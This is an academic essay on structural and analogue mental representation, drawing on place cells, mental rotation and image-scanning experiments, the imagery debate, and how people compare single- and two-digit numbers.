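They contrast a map with a thermostat, in which a metal strip bends as the room warms and switches the furnace on or off. Suppose somebody alters the strip so that its shape at 33 degrees is closer to its shape at 17 than to its shape at 34. The thermostat works as before, as long as each shape still puts the furnace in the right state. Rearranging the towns on a map in a similar way would make the map useless. The thermostat example is less clear-cut than they suggest, however. In many models, the strip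 touches a contact when the room is cold enough, and turning a dial moves that contact. Whether the furnace runs then depends on how far the strip has bent relative to the contact. A strip whose shapes were out of order would no longer work with the dial, so these thermostats do seem to depend on the order.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that the match between the map and the territory helps cause the traveller's success. In their view, the seemingly simpler explanation, that the map's structure causes success by itself, confuses what a system does with whether it succeeds. Changing a rat's internal map of a maze will change where the rat runs, but whether it still finds the food also depends on the maze. If somebody rebuilt the maze to fit the new map, the rat would do as well as before. The map's structure therefore has no stable connection with success unless one also considers what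 the map is of.

To apply the condition to language models, Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, distinguishes two ways a match can fail to be exploited. First, the system may not respond to the internal relation that matches. In an example of Shea's, slight differences in colour between a brain's neurons happen to match some relation in the environment, but no process in the brain responds to the colours. Second, the system may respond to the internal relation, but the match may have nothing to do with its success. The distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might, by chance, match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the brain uses the distances between its patterns, the asteroids don't help to explain how the frog catches flies.

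### Place cells and routes

The usual example of an exploited match is the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in navigation. It contains place cells, each of which fires mainly when the rat is in a particular part of its surroundings. Cells for nearby places tend to activate each other, so co-activation matches the distance between places. The physical arrangement of the cells does not, as Artiga reports that two neighbouring cells are no more likely to represent nearby places than any other two. Maley describes nearby place cells as representing nearby locations, which is a mistake if "nearby" refers to the cells' positions.

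Suppose a rat can reach some food either through place A or through places B, C and D. Before the rat sets off, activity can spread from the cell for the starting point to the cell for the food's location, either through A's cell in two steps or through the cells for B, C and D in four. A mechanism that selects the sequence with fewer steps will select the shorter route if neighbouring places along the routes are about equally far apart.

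Suppose an experimenter cuts the link between A's cell and the food's cell and adds a link between B's cell and the food's cell, although a wall separates B from the food. Each cell still fires in its own place, so a table listing the place for each cell would not change. But the shortest sequence of cells now runs through B, so the rat heads for the wall. It fails to reach the food because the links between the cells no longer match the paths between the places.

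The evidence that rats plan in this way is incomplete. Researchers have recorded place cells firing before a run in the same order as during it, which suggests that the rat is anticipating the route. But Artiga, following Shea, only supposes that rats choose a route by comparing the lengths of such sequences, and Gładziejewski and Miłkowski say only that they may. They also describe distorting the links between cells as an experiment one can imagine. Place cells clearly illustrate what exploitation would involve and are a plausible case of it.

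The visual cortex looks more like a map, but may be a worse example of representation. In its first area, V1, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. Maley counts this as structural representation. Artiga points out that the layout may exist only because strongly connected cells use less energy when they are close together. If so, one could move the cells around without changing their connections, and the animal would see just as well. The layout meets Maley's condition, because distances across V1 are real magnitudes that match distances in the visual field. But on this hypothesis, the brain does not exploit the layout.

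### Are structural and analogue representation the same?

In 2026, Maley argued that "structural" and "analogue" are two names for one kind of representation. An array of thermometers across a region gives a map of its temperatures, even though a single thermometer seems very different from a map. A black-and-white photograph also matches two structures at once. Positions in the photograph match positions in the scene, and the grey level at each point matches the amount of light at the corresponding point in the scene. On Maley's view, a structural representation is an analogue representation with more dimensions.

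He also argues that we should distinguish a representation from any operations that use it. A simple wind gauge represents wind speed by how fast its head rotates, and does little more than keep a running average. The Norden bombsight, a mechanical computer for aiming bombs, represents wind speed by the angle of a dial, and several thousand moving parts then use that angle to calculate when to release the bombs. The bombsight's calculation is far more complex, but both devices represent wind speed by a magnitude that grows with it.

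Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, denies that having an analogue format is the same as being a structural representation. A system has an analogue format if the relations between its vehicles mirror relations between their contents, but structural representation occurs only when some computation acts on the relations between the vehicles. Mallory thinks that attention heads, a component of many language models, perform such computations. An analogue format can be useful even without them, because a little noise in a vehicle changes its content only a little, whereas on a map with randomly assigned shades, a slight change in shade can change the content a lot. Adding dimensions to an analogue format doesn't make it a structural representation, because a medium can vary in ways that no computation responds to.

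Mallory previously defined both kinds of representation by a partial isomorphism, a one-to-one match between some of the vehicles and some of the contents, but now agrees with Maley that a homomorphism is better. Maley's reason was the limited resolution of instruments, whereas Mallory wants several vehicles to be able to share one content and sees no reason why a system of representation should not contain duplicates. In Maley's case, the order has to be "no greater than" and not "less than". If 20.2 and 20.4 degrees both give a column of 20 centimetres, the first temperature is less than the second, but the first height is not.

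Much of this dispute is about words. Consider a light-sensitive cell that fires faster in brighter light, where each firing rate has its own effect on the rest of the system and no process compares one rate with another. Maley would call this structural representation and Mallory would not, but they could still agree about everything the cell does. Mallory's usage has the advantage of distinguishing systems that use the relations from systems that don't. Maley's usage lets researchers identify a format before they know what the system does with it, as is often the case with a brain or a trained network.

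Newman's diagram of acquaintances provides a more substantial objection to Maley's claim that structural representations always use magnitudes. Two dots in the diagram either have a line between them or don't, and the length of the line represents nothing. Yet somebody could use the diagram to find a chain of introductions from Ana to Cara, and would fail if the lines were wrong. Maley might answer that the diagram is symbolic, or that the number of lines in a chain is a magnitude. The first answer would exclude much of what people ordinarily call maps, including many railway diagrams. The second fits the search for the shortest chain, but doesn't explain how the individual lines represent who knows whom.

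### One kind or several?

Artiga doubts that any definition of structural representation picks out a distinctive and useful kind. He considers five definitions, each stricter than the last, and finds an example that meets each one:

1. The match explains how the system uses each vehicle. A cricket has a cell that responds to the ultrasound of hunting bats, and we can suppose that it fires 50 times faster when the sound is present.
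2. The match also explains how the system uses the relation between vehicles. Bees learn to associate yellow with nectar, and the strength of the association corresponds to a real connection between the two.
3. Some component responds to the relation. On one hypothesis, the brain represents a yellow circle by making the cells for "yellow" and "round" fire in step, and other cells detect the timing.
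4. The system performs several mathematical operations on the vehicles. An insect may store the view from a place where it found food, calculate how the present view differs, and move so as to reduce the difference.
5. The system can use the vehicles offline, when the surroundings are not driving them. Place cells meet this condition if rats use them for planning.

The cricket's cell shows why the weakest definition is too weak. If an injection made the cell fire 100 times faster instead of 50, the cricket would escape bats just as well, as long as each state still went with the presence or absence of the sound. The bees do depend on a relation. If a child painted all the flowers in a garden pink, bees might learn to associate pink with nectar, but the association would stop helping them once the paint was gone.

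Artiga's first doubt about the stricter definitions is that their extra conditions explain more than the match does. Even the cricket's cell relies on a match of some sort, so a match can't explain why place cells are a much better example of representation. The ability to plan a route through places the rat isn't in seems a better explanation. His second doubt is that the conditions don't naturally occur together. Simple detectors can work offline, for example, as a body clock does when it keeps time for days without light.

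The first doubt doesn't show that the match is unnecessary. Sequences of place-cell activity would not help a rat find food unless they matched real paths, and Artiga himself accepts that such matches can explain success. The second doubt is harder to answer for anyone who wants all five conditions in one definition. Maley avoids it by treating offline use and mathematical richness as features of a system's computations, not its representations, but exploitation then needs a separate account.

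Facchin (2024) argues in *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics* that philosophers have used one term for four different things. As Maley summarises them, a map is a single vehicle whose structure matches its target, and a space is a range of vehicles, such as the possible heights of the liquid in a thermometer. In a simulation, the steps of a computation match the steps of some process, and in the dynamics type, vehicles change as their targets change. Maley replies that time is just another dimension, and that maps are hard to distinguish from spaces because an array of thermometers forms a heat map, which looks like a single vehicle, although each thermometer is supposed to have many vehicles.

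Maley's reply about simulations is less convincing. Facchin's example is a program that tracks a shop's stock. When the shop has 50 lamps and sells 3, the program subtracts 3 and stores 47. Maley objects that almost any program would count as structural in this sense, so the term would exclude too little. He is right that the program's format need not be analogue. But its success depends on a match between subtraction and selling. If it subtracted 2 for every 3 lamps sold, it would record more lamps than the shop had. Exploiting such a match therefore can't separate analogue from digital systems. The numerals "50" and "47" stand in the right relation only because the program follows the rules of arithmetic, whereas a 50-centimetre column is taller than a 47-centimetre one regardless of any rules.

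### A test for any system

We can therefore test a proposed structural representation by asking whether its vehicles have the relation in their own right and whether anything in the system depends on it. The scrambled thermometer fails the first test, and the statue of Tesla fails the second. The stock program depends on a match, but its rules create that match, so it also fails the first test. Place cells pass both if rats plan routes by comparing sequences.

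The second question calls for an experiment that changes the relation between vehicles while each vehicle keeps its own cause and effects. Suppose a printer swaps the shades for two population densities on the map with 100 shades of red, and makes the same swap in the key. A reader who looks up each shade in the key will still get every density right, but a reader who assumes the darker of two areas is more crowded will now make mistakes, because only this reader was using the order of the shades.

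## What do the times for rotating and scanning mental images show?

Psychologists had no way to swap two representations in a person's head, so in the 1970s they tried to work out the format of mental images from how long people took to use them. Two experiments became the best-known evidence that mental images are analogue. In one, people rotated objects in their minds, and in the other they moved their attention across an imagined map.

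### Turning blocks in the mind

In *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, Shepard and Metzler (1971) showed eight adults pairs of line drawings, each depicting ten cubes joined into an arm with three right-angled bends. In half of the pairs, the two objects had the same shape but differed in orientation by a multiple of 20 degrees, from 0 to 180. In the other half, one object was a mirror image of the other, so no rotation could make them match. The mirror images prevented people from answering by spotting a feature that only one object had. Each person judged 1,600 pairs, pulling one lever for "same" and another for "different".

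When the shapes were the same, people took about one second to respond at 0 degrees and between four and six seconds at 180 degrees, depending on the person. The times rose in a nearly straight line between those angles. Shepard and Metzler tested each person's times for curvature, separately for two types of rotation, and found no significant curvature in any of the 16 cases. They put the average rate at roughly 60 degrees per second, which is at the fast end of the range their other figures imply. An increase of three seconds over 180 degrees gives 60 degrees per second, and an increase of five seconds gives 36.

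The rotations were either in the plane of the page or in depth. Turning a drawing on the page leaves its lines in the same arrangement, but turning the object in depth makes some lines longer and others shorter. Rotations in depth took no longer, though they should have been harder if people were matching flat drawings. People therefore seem to have represented the objects as three-dimensional. All eight people said they had imagined turning one object until it faced the same way as the other, and that they could do this only up to a certain speed.

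The slope of the line relating response time to angle is a better measure of rotation than the total response time, because people needed a second even at 0 degrees, when there was nothing to rotate. Researchers still sometimes treat the whole response time as rotation time, as *What contributes to our perception of the Shepard Tabletop Illusion?* does. Shepard and Metzler tentatively suggested that rotation might account for 80 per cent of a typical response, because telling people the axis and direction in advance saved them no more than 20 per cent. Their estimate looks too high, because the second needed at 0 degrees was about a third of the average response to matching pairs, which took about 2.9 seconds.

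### Scanning an island

Kosslyn, Reiser and Ball (1978), in *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information*, asked 11 students to memorise a map of an invented island. It had seven locations, including a hut, a tree and a well, and the 21 distances between them were all different. The students practised until they could draw every location to within 0.64 centimetres of its correct position. They then pictured the map, focused on one object and heard the name of a second. If the second object was on the map, they imagined a black speck flying straight to it as fast as possible, and pressed a button when it arrived. The time they took to respond rose in a straight line with distance on the map, with a correlation of 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

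A list could produce a similar result if people went through it item by item, because places far apart on a map often have more things between them. Kosslyn and his co-authors therefore had 12 students picture three letters on a line and scan from one end to a named letter. That letter was about 5, 10 or 15 centimetres away, with zero, one or two letters in between. Scanning took longer when the distance was greater and when there were more letters in between, and neither effect depended on the other. A list that recorded only the order of the letters would not explain the effect of distance.

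A list could also record distances, for example with blank entries as spacers. To test this, Kosslyn and colleagues had 11 other students picture the island and focus on an object, but then just decide as fast as possible whether the second object was on the map. The correlation between response time and distance fell to 0.09. The researchers argued that a list with spacers should have produced a distance effect here too. That doesn't follow if people can answer "is there a well on the island?" without going through the list.

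Their evidence that images preserve exact distances was weaker. In a fourth experiment, 16 students pictured a face at different sizes and moved their attention from its mouth to its eyes. They generally took longer with larger faces, as expected. For correct "true" answers with half-size faces, each extra 2.54 centimetres on the original drawing added 109 milliseconds, so the increase should have been about twice as large for full-size faces. The times didn't fit that prediction. The researchers then supposed that people had halved the face's area instead of its length, which didn't fit either. The average of the two predictions did fit, but they chose it after seeing the data, so it is poor evidence for an exact scale.

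### From times to format

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how findings on mental rotation suggested that analogue representation has an important role in thinking, and so seemed to cause difficulties for the model of the mind as a digital computer. The inference has four steps:

1. People take longer as the angle or distance grows, by about the same amount for each extra degree or centimetre.
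2. The process therefore passes through intermediate states. To turn an object by 60 degrees, the mind represents it at 20 degrees and then at 40 degrees on the way.
3. The process passes through these states in order because of how the vehicles are organised, with the vehicle for 40 degrees between those for 20 and 60.
4. The vehicle therefore has an ordered magnitude that varies with the angle or distance, so the representation is analogue.

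The third step links time to format. Without it, the times are evidence only about the order in which the mind represents different angles. A program could store an angle as a numeral and subtract one degree at a time until it reached zero. It would take twice as long from 120 degrees as from 60 and pass through every whole number of degrees on the way, even though its numerals are digital.

An analogue vehicle doesn't have to pass through intermediate states either. The mid-century analogue computers that Maley describes had components that jumped from one voltage to another. A person using a paper map can slide a finger from the hut to the well, or lift it and put it down at the well. The distances on the map are the same in both cases.

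### What people know about seeing

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1981 that people produce these times by using tacit knowledge, which they have but may not be able to put into words. On this view, people who imagine a speck crossing an island try to recreate what they would see if a real speck crossed it. They know that longer journeys take longer, and they time their responses accordingly. Pylyshyn (2002), in *Mental imagery*, gives the example of imagining a performance of the *Minute Waltz* in vivid detail. If the imagined performance didn't take about a minute, the person would not have done the task properly. The minute comes from what the person knows about the piece, so it isn't evidence about the format of musical images.

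Pylyshyn asks whether a pattern of results is "cognitively penetrable", meaning that it changes in a rationally appropriate way when people's beliefs or understanding of the task change. If it does, he attributes it to their knowledge and goals rather than to a fixed mechanism. If instructions don't change the pattern, it might still come from knowledge, because people don't always give up a belief when told it is false.

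He and Liam Bannon applied the test to scanning by showing people a map with a light at each location. Whenever one light went on, another went off. People then imagined the map and pressed a button when they could "see" the next light. Their response times were unrelated to the distance between the lights. In another experiment, people focused on one place on an imagined map and then gave the compass direction to it from a second place. They had to consider the map from the second place, but distance again had no effect.

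These experiments refute the claim that people must scan an image to get from one part of it to another. They don't establish that images lack analogue distances, because people might be able to jump across an analogue image, just as they can lift a finger from a paper map. In Kosslyn's earlier island experiments, the distance effect also disappeared when people no longer had to consult their images. He took this as evidence that the effect came from using images. Pylyshyn replies that if people can scan at any speed or not at all, the supposed distances in the image don't explain the times.

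Defenders of images cite Michel Denis and Maryvonne Carfantan's finding that people often failed to predict the results of imagery experiments, which suggests that people were not reproducing times they expected. Pylyshyn objects that this tests the wrong knowledge, because a person can know what it is like to look across a map without being able to predict the result of a psychology experiment. His account also doesn't require people to guess what the experimenter wants, so it doesn't matter that nobody in the island experiment suspected the hypothesis.

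Ronald Finke and Steven Pinker asked people to judge whether an arrow pointed at a dot. The participants correctly predicted that judgments would take longer for more distant dots, but not that they would also take longer for the very nearest. Pylyshyn points out that Finke and Pinker hadn't expected this either, and suggests that some other mechanism, such as crowding of attention, slowed responses to the nearest dots. This is plausible, but it means that tacit knowledge doesn't explain all the response times in the experiment.

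Borst and Kosslyn (2008) compared scanning a mental image with scanning something visible. The rates were highly correlated, although people scanned more slowly when they had to build the image from long-term memory. If the correlation reflects differences between individuals, Pylyshyn's account can't explain it only by people's general knowledge that longer journeys take longer. The account must also assume that people have some knowledge of how fast they themselves scan a visible scene. They may have it, so the result doesn't refute the account.

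Another objection is that tacit knowledge explains too much. Pylyshyn says that it would be odd if most imagery experiments didn't match what happens in seeing, and that the obvious explanation would then be that people lacked the relevant knowledge or misunderstood the task, so it is hard to see what times would count against his account. Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis (2002) reply that tacit knowledge is not a complete explanation, if it is one at all, and that it is unclear what sort of theory Pylyshyn favours. Slezak (2002), in *What Happened to the Imagery Debate?*, is more sympathetic to Pylyshyn but agrees that tacit knowledge only indicates where a theory might be found. Pylyshyn's null hypothesis is that imagery uses the same format as other reasoning, and he admits that he doesn't really believe it.

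Rotation is harder for Pylyshyn to explain than scanning. In 1981 he claimed that instructions could influence both, but he later accepted that when people compare objects with mirror images, changing their beliefs does not seem to alter the straight-line rise in response time with angle. He now attributes the rise to limited working memory, because turning a shape a little at a time makes it easier to keep track of its parts. He also denies that people turn the whole figure at once. Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter recorded people's eye movements during Shepard and Metzler's task and found that they looked back and forth between the two drawings many times. In Pylyshyn's own experiment, the rate of "rotation" depended on how natural a part of the figure people were looking for, which a rigid turn of the whole figure would not explain.

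### Anderson's mimicry argument

The psychologist John Anderson argued in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978) that behaviour alone could not settle the dispute. He reasoned that any theory of mental images combines a format with processes, so a theorist can change the format and still predict the same behaviour by changing the processes.

Suppose that a theory uses pictures. It has a process E that encodes a stimulus S as a picture, a process T that transforms one picture into another, and a process D that turns a picture into a response. Let *f* translate each picture into a description, such as a set of statements about lines and angles, and let *f*⁻¹ translate the description back. A rival theory that uses descriptions can then have these processes:

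- E\*(S) = *f*(E(S)), so it encodes the stimulus as the description of the picture;
- T\* = *f* ∘ T ∘ *f*⁻¹, so it translates a description into a picture, transforms the picture and translates the result into a new description;
- D\* = D ∘ *f*⁻¹, so it translates the final description into a picture and responds as the first theory does.

When the process in the first theory turns picture *I* into picture *J*, the process in the second turns *f*(*I*) into *f*(*J*). The two processes go through corresponding states and end with the same response. If corresponding steps take equally long, the theories also predict the same response times.

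Anderson answers the objection that the rival theory seems to use hidden pictures by saying that the formula proves only that a suitable process exists, and that there is usually a simpler one. In his example, people decide whether a tilted letter is normal or mirror-reversed. A picture theory might represent the letter R as a grid of filled and empty squares and turn the grid in small steps until the letter is upright. A description theory might list the lines of the R, their lengths and the angles between them, along with the tilt of the whole letter. It then needs only to change the tilt in steps, for example from 60 degrees to 50 and so on down to 0. If each step covers 10 degrees and takes a sixth of a second, a letter tilted by 60 degrees takes six steps and one second in both theories.

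Stephen Kosslyn and James Pomerantz had objected that there is no reason to expect people to rotate a description in small steps. They argued that a half-turn should be especially easy, since it only requires swapping left with right and top with bottom. Anderson answered that small steps are just as arbitrary for pictures, because a computer can calculate a 180-degree turn on a grid as quickly as a one-degree turn. He made the same point about the distance effect, the finding that people compare two items faster the further apart they are in an order.

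The argument assumes that the translation preserves every distinction the original theory makes. A theory that records only whether a letter is "upright" or "tilted" can't mimic one that distinguishes 20 degrees from 40. The argument also assumes that the theorist is free to choose the processes and their speeds. The general formula has to fit two translations and a transformation into the time that the original theory needs for the transformation alone, so the rival may have to work faster. Anderson acknowledged that knowledge of the brain might rule this out, but thought that nobody knew enough to do so. He also allowed that simplicity or efficiency might favour one theory.

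Timing can still rule out many theories. In Shepard and Metzler's experiment, response times rose in a straight line with the angle between the block figures. This is evidence against any theory, whether it uses pictures or descriptions, on which people compared the figures equally fast at every angle or reversed them in a single quick step at 180 degrees. But timing can identify a format only with independent evidence about which processes the mind can use and how long they take.

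People can produce similar times in different ways. *Mental Rotation*, a study of children, distinguishes turning a whole shape from comparing it part by part, and describes a mixture of the two. In the eye-movement study *Uncovering the cognitive processes underlying mental rotation*, the researchers told people which rotation strategy to use. Response times rose almost linearly with angle, and strategy accounted for only about 0.1 per cent of their variation (p = 0.768).

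### People without visual imagery

People with aphantasia can't voluntarily form visual images, or can form only very faint ones. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* discusses a man known as MX, who suddenly found that he could no longer picture his wife's face. He did a mental rotation task as accurately as ten people of similar age and occupation. Their response times rose with the angle and then fell at 180 degrees, while his rose between 0 and 40 degrees, stayed almost flat until 160 and, if anything, rose again at 180. He said he had compared the angles between the objects by looking at them, which took longer overall.

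MX's results indicate that people can do the task accurately without the steady rise in time, so the rise comes from a method and not from the task itself. Somebody who believes in analogue images would expect this if MX had lost the images that other people rotate. But Pylyshyn could say that MX still knew how objects look when they turn, and just no longer tried to act this out. The drop at 180 degrees among the other ten people fits the shortcut that Kosslyn and Pomerantz expected from descriptions. It doesn't establish that those people used descriptions, because one can also flip a picture.

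Later studies of aphantasia suggest something similar. *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* reports that people with the condition have been at least as accurate as others at mental rotation, but that several studies found they took longer. A longer average time doesn't necessarily mean slower rotation, since an extra second at every angle would raise the line plotting time against angle without making it steeper. According to the review, Pounder and colleagues suggest that people with aphantasia may use non-visual processes, and one patient described relying on a sense of space and movement. Such processes could still use an analogue format, since a magnitude in the brain doesn't have to produce a visual experience.

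### Evidence from the brain

Anderson thought that decisive physiological evidence could in principle settle the question, and Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis regard knowledge of the brain as crucial. Pylyshyn is more sceptical. In *Is the "imagery debate" over?* he recalls disagreeing with the psychologist Jacques Mehler, who trusted brain imaging to choose between theories. Pylyshyn accepts that imagery and vision may share some mechanisms, but argues that this is little evidence about their format, because the same brain areas would also be active if the brain used descriptions for both.

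*Supplementary motor area is deactivated during mental rotation tasks with biomechanical constraints* reports a brain-imaging study of a related task, in which people responded to pictures of hands. They took an average of 1,502 milliseconds for upright hands, 1,607 for hands turned by 90 degrees, 1,984 at 180 degrees and 1,856 at 270. A turn of 270 degrees in one direction is the same as a turn of 90 in the other, so the angle alone doesn't explain why people took about a quarter of a second longer at 270 than at 90. They may have imagined moving their own hands, which turn further in some directions than in others. The main finding was that activity fell in an area that helps to plan movements. This is evidence about which parts of the brain take part in the task, but it doesn't show whether anything in them increases or decreases with the angle of the imagined hand.

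Brain activity would provide more direct evidence if it moved through intermediate values as a person mentally rotated an object, and if experimenters could change it. At 60 degrees per second, pushing the activity forward by the equivalent of 20 degrees should make the person finish a third of a second early, and a push half as large should save half as much time. Changes to a numeral would not have such proportional effects, because changing one of its digits by one could alter the angle by 1 degree or by 100.

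## Do people compare numbers on a continuum or digit by digit?

Numerals on paper are digital, but a reader doesn't have to compare them as symbols. To tell which of two numbers is larger, someone could apply a rule to the digits, or turn each number into a mental magnitude and compare the magnitudes, much as one compares two columns of liquid. Response times can differ between these methods when the numbers have two digits, which makes number comparison a better test of format than rotating or scanning an image.

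### Single digits

Moyer and Landauer (1967), in *Time required for Judgements of Numerical Inequality*, timed people as they chose the larger of two digits. People chose faster when the digits were further apart, so a pair like 2 and 9 took less time than a pair like 5 and 6. This distance effect is surprising, since an educated adult is equally certain of both answers. It is the opposite of what should happen if people count from one digit to the other, an explanation Moyer and Landauer considered, because counting from 2 to 9 should take longer than counting from 5 to 6. They also considered that people might have memorised the answer for every pair, which gives no obvious reason for distance to matter.

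The same effect was already known from comparisons of things people can see, such as the lengths of bars. In Moyer and Landauer (1973), in *Determinants of reaction time for digit inequality judgments*, the two psychologists reported that the times for digits fitted an equation that A. T. Welford had proposed for judgements of physical magnitudes. If L is the larger number and S the smaller, the part of the response time that depends on the numbers is proportional to

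log(L / (L − S)).

With natural logarithms, the equation gives 0.12 for 1 and 9 but 2.20 for 8 and 9. It gives 0.69 for 1 and 2, which are the same distance apart as 8 and 9. The equation therefore also predicts a size effect, in which people compare small numbers faster than large ones at the same distance. Moyer and Landauer inferred that people may compare digits by a process like the one they use for physical magnitudes.

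A noisy continuum would produce both effects. Suppose that reading a 5 puts a mark on an internal line, and that the mark lands in a slightly different place each time. Over many readings, the marks form a bell curve centred on 5. Suppose the marks for every other number form a similar curve centred on that number, and each curve has a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 1. The curves for 5 and 6 then overlap, and a mark for 5 lands above a mark for 6 about 24 per cent of the time. The curves for 5 and 9 hardly overlap, so a mark for 5 lands above a mark for 9 only about 0.2 per cent of the time.

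A person can compensate for the overlap by taking several marks for each number and comparing the averages. With 16 marks for each number, the curves for the averages are four times narrower, so the person would be as accurate with 5 and 6 as with 5 and 9 on a single mark. If each mark takes time, comparing the closer pair takes longer. Dehaene (2007) describes a general version for numbers of dots, in which the centre and width of each curve depend on the number. If the curves for large numbers are wider, or their centres are closer together, the curves for 8 and 9 overlap more than those for 1 and 2, as expected from Weber's law.

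However, a distance effect doesn't require a continuum. *Is Numerical Comparison Digital?* (Dehaene, Dupoux and Mehler, 1990) describes a model by William Banks and his colleagues in which people first label each digit "large" or "small". People can answer at once if the labels differ, but need extra time if the labels match. The boundary between large and small varies at random. Suppose it is equally likely to fall in any of the eight gaps between 1 and 9, and that matching labels add 200 milliseconds. The digits 2 and 3 get different labels only if the boundary falls in the gap between them, so comparing them takes an extra 175 milliseconds on average. The digits 2 and 8 have six gaps between them, so comparing them takes an extra 50 milliseconds on average.

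### Tens and units

Dehaene and his co-authors point out that number comparison can't be entirely analogue, because people start by seeing numerals. According to *Parallel and serial processes in number-to-quantity conversion*, a reader has to identify each digit and assign it to its place before turning it into a quantity, since the digit 2 means two in "32" and twenty in "23". The dispute is about whether the comparison itself uses the digits or a magnitude calculated from them.

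Suppose people have to decide whether a number is larger than 55. If they compare the tens first and look at the units only when the tens match, 61 and 69 should take equally long, because the 6 is enough to decide in both cases. If they compare whole magnitudes, 69 should be faster because it is further from 55. Hinrichs, Yurko and Hu tested this in 1981 with numbers from 11 to 99 and found that response times fell smoothly with distance, including within a decade. But they also found unexpected jumps at 49–50 and 59–60, with slower responses throughout the fifties.

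Dehaene and colleagues repeated the experiment with 35 French volunteers and got almost the same results. Response times correlated at 0.91 with the logarithm of the distance from 55. Outside the fifties, response times fell by about 2.6 milliseconds for each unit further from 55, close to the 3.0 expected from a smooth curve. The jumps reappeared, including one of 84 milliseconds between 49 and 50. With 65 as the standard, a new group of 40 people showed no jumps. With 66, the jumps returned, including one of 170 milliseconds between 69 and 70. The researchers suggested that the repeated digit in 55 and 66 drew people's attention to numbers that began with it. They concluded that the jumps came from reading the numerals, and that people then compared whole magnitudes.

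Another possible explanation for the influence of the units is that people compare the tens and the units at the same time, and the units might interfere. When someone compares 37 with 55, the 3 is smaller than 5 but the 7 is larger, so the units would slow the response. This conflict doesn't arise with 33, because both digits are smaller than 5. A model based on this idea explained 92 per cent of the variance in response times in the first experiment, against 83 per cent for a curve based on distance alone, although the model had five adjustable parameters and the curve had two. The model also explained why people responded to numbers ending in 0 about as fast as to numbers ending in 5 from the same decade. Comparisons with zero are slow, so a 0 in the units would be processed too late to interfere, and a 5 would not interfere because it matches the 5 in 55.

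To separate the two explanations, Dehaene and colleagues showed 20 people one digit of a number 50 milliseconds before the other. If the units interfere, showing them first should increase their influence. The model predicted that the units' influence would be in the ratio 1:2:3 for tens first, both together and units first, but the measured slopes were 2.9, 3.7 and 3.7 milliseconds per unit. This counts against a race between two independent comparisons. However, people responded more slowly when the tens came first, even when the tens were enough to give the answer, so they seem to have waited for the second digit. If they started comparing only when they had both digits, showing one earlier would have made little difference.

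### Two pairs that differ by 15

Always using 55 as the standard makes it hard to separate the effect of distance from the effect of the units digit. For example, 69 is further from 55 than 61 is, but its units digit is also larger than 5, while that of 61 is smaller. Either difference could make 69 easier to compare with 55. An experiment that shows two new numbers on every trial can separate the two effects, because it can keep the distance constant while the units digits change.

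The numbers 42 and 57 differ by 15, and so do 47 and 62. Psychologists call the first pair compatible because 57 has both the larger tens digit and the larger units digit. They call the second incompatible because 62 has the larger tens digit but the smaller units digit. Nuerk et al. (2001), in *Decade breaks in the mental number line*, tested whether people represent tens and units separately, and found that they are slower to compare incompatible pairs. Nuerk, Weger and Willmes (2004) wrote in *On the perceptual generality of the unit decade compatibility effect* that this was inconsistent with a single mental number line that represents each two-digit number as a whole.

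Comparing the tens first can't explain the effect either. The tens differ by two in 47 and 62 but by only one in 42 and 57, so the incompatible pair should be faster, if anything. A single number line that is compressed for large numbers could explain why it is slower, because 62 is only 1.32 times as large as 47, whereas 57 is 1.36 times as large as 42. But compression can't explain the effect for 37 and 52, the incompatible pair used as an example in *Cognitive control in number magnitude processing* (Huber, Mann and colleagues, 2014). These numbers also differ by 15, and 52 is 1.41 times as large as 37, so compression should make them easier to compare than 42 and 57. The units therefore have their own influence on the comparison.

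Later studies have replicated the finding. *Age-related effects in magnitude and place-value processing* reports both distance and compatibility effects in every range of numbers it tested, including four-digit numbers. Janssen, Knops and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Whisper Their Names*, replicated the compatibility effect with 60 French speakers and found a further effect of French number words. For example, the digits of 72 and 85 are compatible, since 7 is less than 8 and 2 is less than 5. But the French for 72 means "sixty-twelve", and twelve is more than the five in "eighty-five", so the pair is incompatible in words. The 1990 experiments had found no sign that French number words affected comparison, but they tested only whether the jumps followed the words, and used only one standard at a time.

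*Two-Digit Number Processing Is Decomposed and Not Analog*, a 2026 conference poster by Sumalvico and Nuerk, presents a meta-analysis of the compatibility effect. The title combines two claims that need separate evidence. The effect is good evidence that people decompose numbers into tens and units, but they could still represent each digit in an analogue format, as a magnitude on a short line of its own. Dehaene and colleagues' interference model assumed a distance effect within each place, so that 9 and 5 took less time to compare than 4 and 5.

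The way an experiment presents numbers may also affect how people compare them. In *Dissociation of Size and Distance Effect in Numerical Magnitude Comparison*, Garsmeur, Morand and Knops (2026) showed 44 people pairs of decimals such as 0.48 and 0.56, which are 0.08 apart but have last digits that differ by 2. Another pair, 0.49 and 0.51, is only 0.02 apart, but the last digits differ by 8. For pairs like these, response times tended to rise with overall distance, which reverses the usual effect. The researchers concluded that people were comparing the last digits. This doesn't quite fit the idea that the units interfere, because the smaller number in these pairs always has the larger last digit, so a bigger difference between the last digits should slow people more. The result would fit if people waited until they had compared both pairs of digits before answering. The evidence is limited,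 since only five of the 44 people individually showed a significant effect of distance on these pairs.

When Garsmeur and colleagues had 41 other people compare one decimal at a time with 0.55, the ordinary distance effect returned. They take this as a sign that a fixed standard encourages people to use whole magnitudes. That may be true, but 0.55 has the same drawback as 55. Within each group of ten, the numbers furthest from the standard also have the last digits that most clearly support the right answer.

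### Numbers as linked symbols

The compatibility effect concerns how people divide a number into digits. In *The Source of the Symbolic Numerical Distance and Size Effects*, Krajcsi, Lengyel and Kojouharova (2016) question whether people compare even single digits on a continuum. They propose that people store numbers the way they might store words, as separate nodes in a network with links of different strengths. They call this a discrete semantic system and suggest that it handles numerals, while an analogue system handles collections of dots.

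In this account, the size effect comes from practice. People see small numbers more often than large ones, and they recognise frequent symbols faster. The distance effect could come from links between each digit and the ideas "large" and "small". If an experiment shows every pair of digits from 1 to 9 equally often, 9 is the larger in 100 per cent of its pairs, 8 in 87.5 per cent, 7 in 75 per cent, and so on down to 0 per cent for 1. Digits that are far apart therefore differ greatly in how strongly they are linked to "large", which makes it easy to choose between them.

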